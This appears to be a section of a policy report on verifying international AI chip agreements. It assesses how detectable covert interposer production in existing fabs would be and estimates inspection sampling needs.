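Buying interposers would be easier than making them. At a rate of a million accelerators a year, a month's supply of interposer wafers fits in 220 boxes, and the wafers weigh about 700 kilograms. The buyer would need no plant, though the seller would have to hide the sale. But a state without mature fabs also has no advanced logic or HBM, so it would have to smuggle those parts too and then learn to assemble them. Smuggling finished accelerators would be simpler. Secret interposer production is therefore mainly a concern in places that already make chips.

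### Signs of a changed product in an old plant

Six of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use satellites to find hidden computing capacity, more than would use any other method. But satellites are almost useless for detecting that a foundry has switched a few machines from display chips to interposers, because its building, cooling plant and traffic stay the same.

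**Power and water.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests electricity monitoring as one way to confirm that a plant has shut down. A change of product is much harder to detect from meter readings. An interposer wafer skips the transistor steps, so it probably takes less electricity and water than the chip wafer it replaces, but ordinary business causes swings of the same size. TrendForce expected the ten largest foundries to use nearly 90% of their eight-inch capacity in 2026, up from around 80% in 2025. That rise is about what the full-interposer line would add to a plant the size of VSMC.

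**Tools and servicing.** Patel and colleagues identified 28 suppliers behind CoWoS and HBM production. Some of them did not receive relatively large orders even during the worldwide shortage of 2023, so one secret line would not stand out in their order books. A large-field scanner such as ASML's XT:260 is a better clue, since few other products need one, but a foundry can avoid buying it by stitching smaller exposures together.

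Service records are more useful than sales records. An engineer who maintains an etcher can probably tell whether it has been cutting holes 100 micrometres deep, because deep etching takes longer and wears the parts differently. The verifier would need the supplier's government to require service reports, and would lose this source if a Chinese plant replaced its foreign machines with domestic ones.

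A mask maker would recognise a set of interposer masks because it has no transistor layers, its wires run for centimetres, and the pads along its edges match an HBM stack. A stitched interposer needs about 36 masks for its wiring, and an independent mask shop would notice an order of that size. But the patterns are coarse enough to make on old equipment, and a large foundry may have its own mask department. A silicon bridge needs fewer masks and has a less recognisable pattern.

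**Material purchases.** The Chinese company Xi'an Eswin sells more than a million blank twelve-inch wafers a month, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026). The 5,500 wafers for a full-interposer line would be about half a percent of those sales. The other materials are copper, silicon oxide, resist and common gases, all of which the plant already buys.

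Customs records would not reveal a secret interposer line that supplies a domestic packager, because its interposers would not cross a border. The records could still help track the memory, as they did when HBM shipments pointed analysts to Intel's Malaysian plant, but they would not have shown who made the bridges.

**Staff.** VSMC expects to employ about 1,600 people, so an eighth of such a plant would employ roughly 200. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and mention chip production among the things these methods could verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblowers remain useful when a violator spreads its work over many small sites, where inspections and satellites are less effective.

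Making interposers is legal, so a technician who handles interposer wafers every day has no reason to suspect anything unless she knows that her employer has declared none. Only the people who prepare the declaration and those who alter the records would know that something was wrong. An agreement could cheaply enable more staff to notice a false declaration by requiring each plant to post its declaration, or at least a statement of whether it makes interposers, where they can read it.

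A verifier that seized or bought an accelerator could cut it open and study the interposer. The via dimensions, the shape of the copper lines, the layer order and any alignment marks along the seams would differ between foundries. If the verifier already had samples from every declared plant, it could compare the interposer with them and perhaps identify the maker. An interposer that matched no declared plant would be strong evidence of a secret line.

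A teardown requires an accelerator, and a state that hides its production would also guard its accelerators. A teardown also cannot show whether an interposer came from a declared or an undeclared wafer if both were made on the same line, and it can only happen after the accelerators have been built.

The table summarises these judgements, which are rough.

| Evidence | New plant | Interposers in an existing plant |
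|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Strong, up to two years ahead | None |
| Power and water | Moderate, from new grid and water connections | Weak |
| Tool sales and servicing | Strong where suppliers are abroad | Weak for sales, moderate for servicing |
| Mask makers | Moderate | Moderate for full interposers, weak for bridges or in-house masks |
| Material purchases | Moderate, as a new customer appears | Weak |
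| Trade data | Strong for imported machines | Weak, but useful for HBM |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Strong | Moderate, if staff know what the plant has declared |
| Teardown | Strong but late | Strong but late, if the plant is undeclared |

A new plant leaves nearly every kind of evidence, but outsiders could learn almost nothing about interposer production at an existing plant beyond what staff, service engineers and mask makers might report.

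### Whether a secret interposer has anything to carry

A state might gain little by hiding interposers. An accelerator also needs processor dies and HBM, and the scarcest part limits output. The dies and HBM come from plants that are easier to list. Of the 48 plants in the OECD's database that can make logic below 20 nanometres, 96% make nothing else, while about three-quarters of the 244 plants that can make mature logic also make other types of chip. Three companies make the HBM. If inspectors accounted for every processor die and HBM stack, none would be left to mount on secret interposers.

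However, the accounts would have gaps, and a small gap is enough to make a secret line worthwhile. Suppose a state diverted 1,000 logic wafers by reporting them as scrap. A wafer holds about 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, so if half of them worked, the state would have 30,000 processors. With one processor in each package, it would need about 2,000 interposer wafers at the yields used earlier. Over six months, that is about 330 wafers a month, less than 1% of the capacity of a plant like VSMC. The state would also need about 240,000 HBM stacks if each package held eight.

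Thirty thousand accelerators would be about 0.1% of the 26 million that DIGITIMES expects companies to ship in 2027, so the diversion could be hard to spot in the production figures. If each matched an H100, they would fill nearly 1,900 groups of 16, a size that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

A state may also have dies and memory left from before the agreement, or make its own. Dies normally wait between production stages, as the unfinished Blackwell chips of 2025 did, so some will be in storage when any agreement starts. The OECD puts China's capacity for logic below 20 nanometres at the equivalent of 173,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. Hsiao judges that China still lags in lithography and at the leading edge, so chips made there would be less powerful, and HBM would probably be scarcer than logic dies.

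The importance of a hidden interposer line therefore depends on how complete the accounts of dies and HBM are. If they are nearly complete, interposer declarations are a backup check, and a secret line would do little harm. If they have gaps, a verifier would want the interposer count to reveal the missing accelerators, but the people who diverted the dies could easily avoid that count too. An interposer count is therefore weakest against a state that has already evaded the die and HBM accounts. It would still catch a company or state that diverted dies but had to get its interposers from a declared foundry.

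A second weakness is that states that design their own processors could use a polymer interposer, which a packaging line can make without a chip plant, if they accept coarser wiring. This would not work for diverted dies, because their contacts fit the interposer they were designed for.

### Stockpiles

A state could also make and store interposers before an agreement took effect. Because each design fits only one product, the stockpile would stay useful only if the state also stored the matching dies. A state that had the interposers, dies and HBM for a product would do better to assemble the accelerators before the agreement began and hide those, because there would then be no later production to detect.

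Storing interposers would make sense in one situation, when a state had dies but was still waiting for HBM. This is plausible because HBM is often the part in shortest supply. Inspectors taking an inventory at the start of an agreement should therefore count unassembled parts as well as finished accelerators.

Some stockpiled parts stay useful longer than others. HBM stacks can go into several products, including ones not yet designed, and silicon bridges can often be used in more than one product too. The bridges for a million accelerators would weigh about a tonne. Processor dies stay useful as long as somebody can package them. Full interposers are the least useful part to stockpile, so inspectors with limited time should probably search a warehouse for memory and dies first.

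An interposer can be copied even though it is specific to one design. A state with diverted dies needs an interposer whose pads match the several hundred thousand copper pillars on the underside of each large die. It could steal the design, or buy an accelerator and photograph the wiring layer by layer, since lines 0.8 micrometres wide show up clearly under an ordinary microscope. It would then have to order masks and qualify the process. This might take nearly a year, which is TrendForce's figure for a new product, so a secret production line for foreign dies would probably run about a generation behind. The delay would matter little to a state that had no other way to get accelerators.

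### Whether findings about covert fabs apply

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today because they would be too large and complex to build, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. Covert plants will become feasible as agreements begin to cover less powerful chips. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect these plants to be larger and easier to find than the data centres that would use the chips, so hidden data centres would be the bigger problem.

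Neither part of this applies well to interposers. The first part depends on complexity and size, but an interposer line is neither complex nor large. The second part assumes that the secret plant is a separate building, but an interposer line can share machines with legal products in a known plant. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment to strengthen controls on covert plants, but this would help little with interposers because mature fabs already own most of the equipment.

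That conclusion does hold for the accelerator as a whole. A state that cannot build a covert processor plant can secretly produce frontier accelerators only from dies diverted from declared plants or already in stock. Making more interposers does not remove this limit.

To find undeclared chip plants, Baker proposes that governments use satellites and other intelligence to spot construction, monitor what suppliers sell, and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. He tentatively rates his whole system, which has at least five layers of defence, as highly reliable. But the system is for cutting-edge AI chips, and he counts their concentrated supply chain as an advantage over nuclear technology. For interposers made in an old plant, satellites and supplier records reveal little, which leaves only short-notice inspections.

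Inspectors need a reason to choose one plant over another, and the history of nuclear inspections suggests that they will rarely find one on their own. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had unusual powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Almost all of these cases were in states that had not accepted the IAEA's strongest inspection rules, so they may understate what inspectors can do with better access.

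Some of the tips came late. Western intelligence services told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Iran disclosed one of its secret plants shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because it had learned that they knew. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, perhaps partly because the missile was not recognisable as a violation until late in its testing. An interposer line would also be hard to recognise as a violation, because nothing about it looks illegal.

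An agreement that relied on tips to trigger inspections would probably miss an existing plant that switched to making interposers. Baker notes that the IAEA's ordinary safeguards allow special inspections of undeclared sites but that, in practice, the agency uses them only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. The same practice would work poorly for interposers, because there would seldom be credible evidence.

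Routine random visits would suit old plants better, because these plants are easy to find and there are relatively few of them. The OECD lists 244 mature-logic plants, far fewer than the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as possible places to hide computing. If two inspectors spent one week a year at each plant, the work would take about eleven full-time inspectors, though the verifier would have to add any suitable plants from among the 375 that the OECD could not classify. States would have to accept visits to plants with no known connection to AI. UMC, for example, would have to give inspectors access to lines that make radio-frequency chips.

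On each visit, inspectors could open boxes at random, as they would at a declared plant, and look for large dies with deep vias and no transistors. If interposers made up 12.5% of the boxes, as they might with the full-interposer line at a plant like VSMC, a sample of 23 boxes would have a 95% chance of including one. For the same chance, inspectors would need to open about 200 boxes if bridges made up 1.5% of them, and about 400 to catch the run of 330 wafers a month in the diversion example. The samples would have to be somewhat larger than this, because interposers make up a smaller share of the boxes than of the wafer starts. They need fewer steps than ordinary chips, so they spend less time in the plant.
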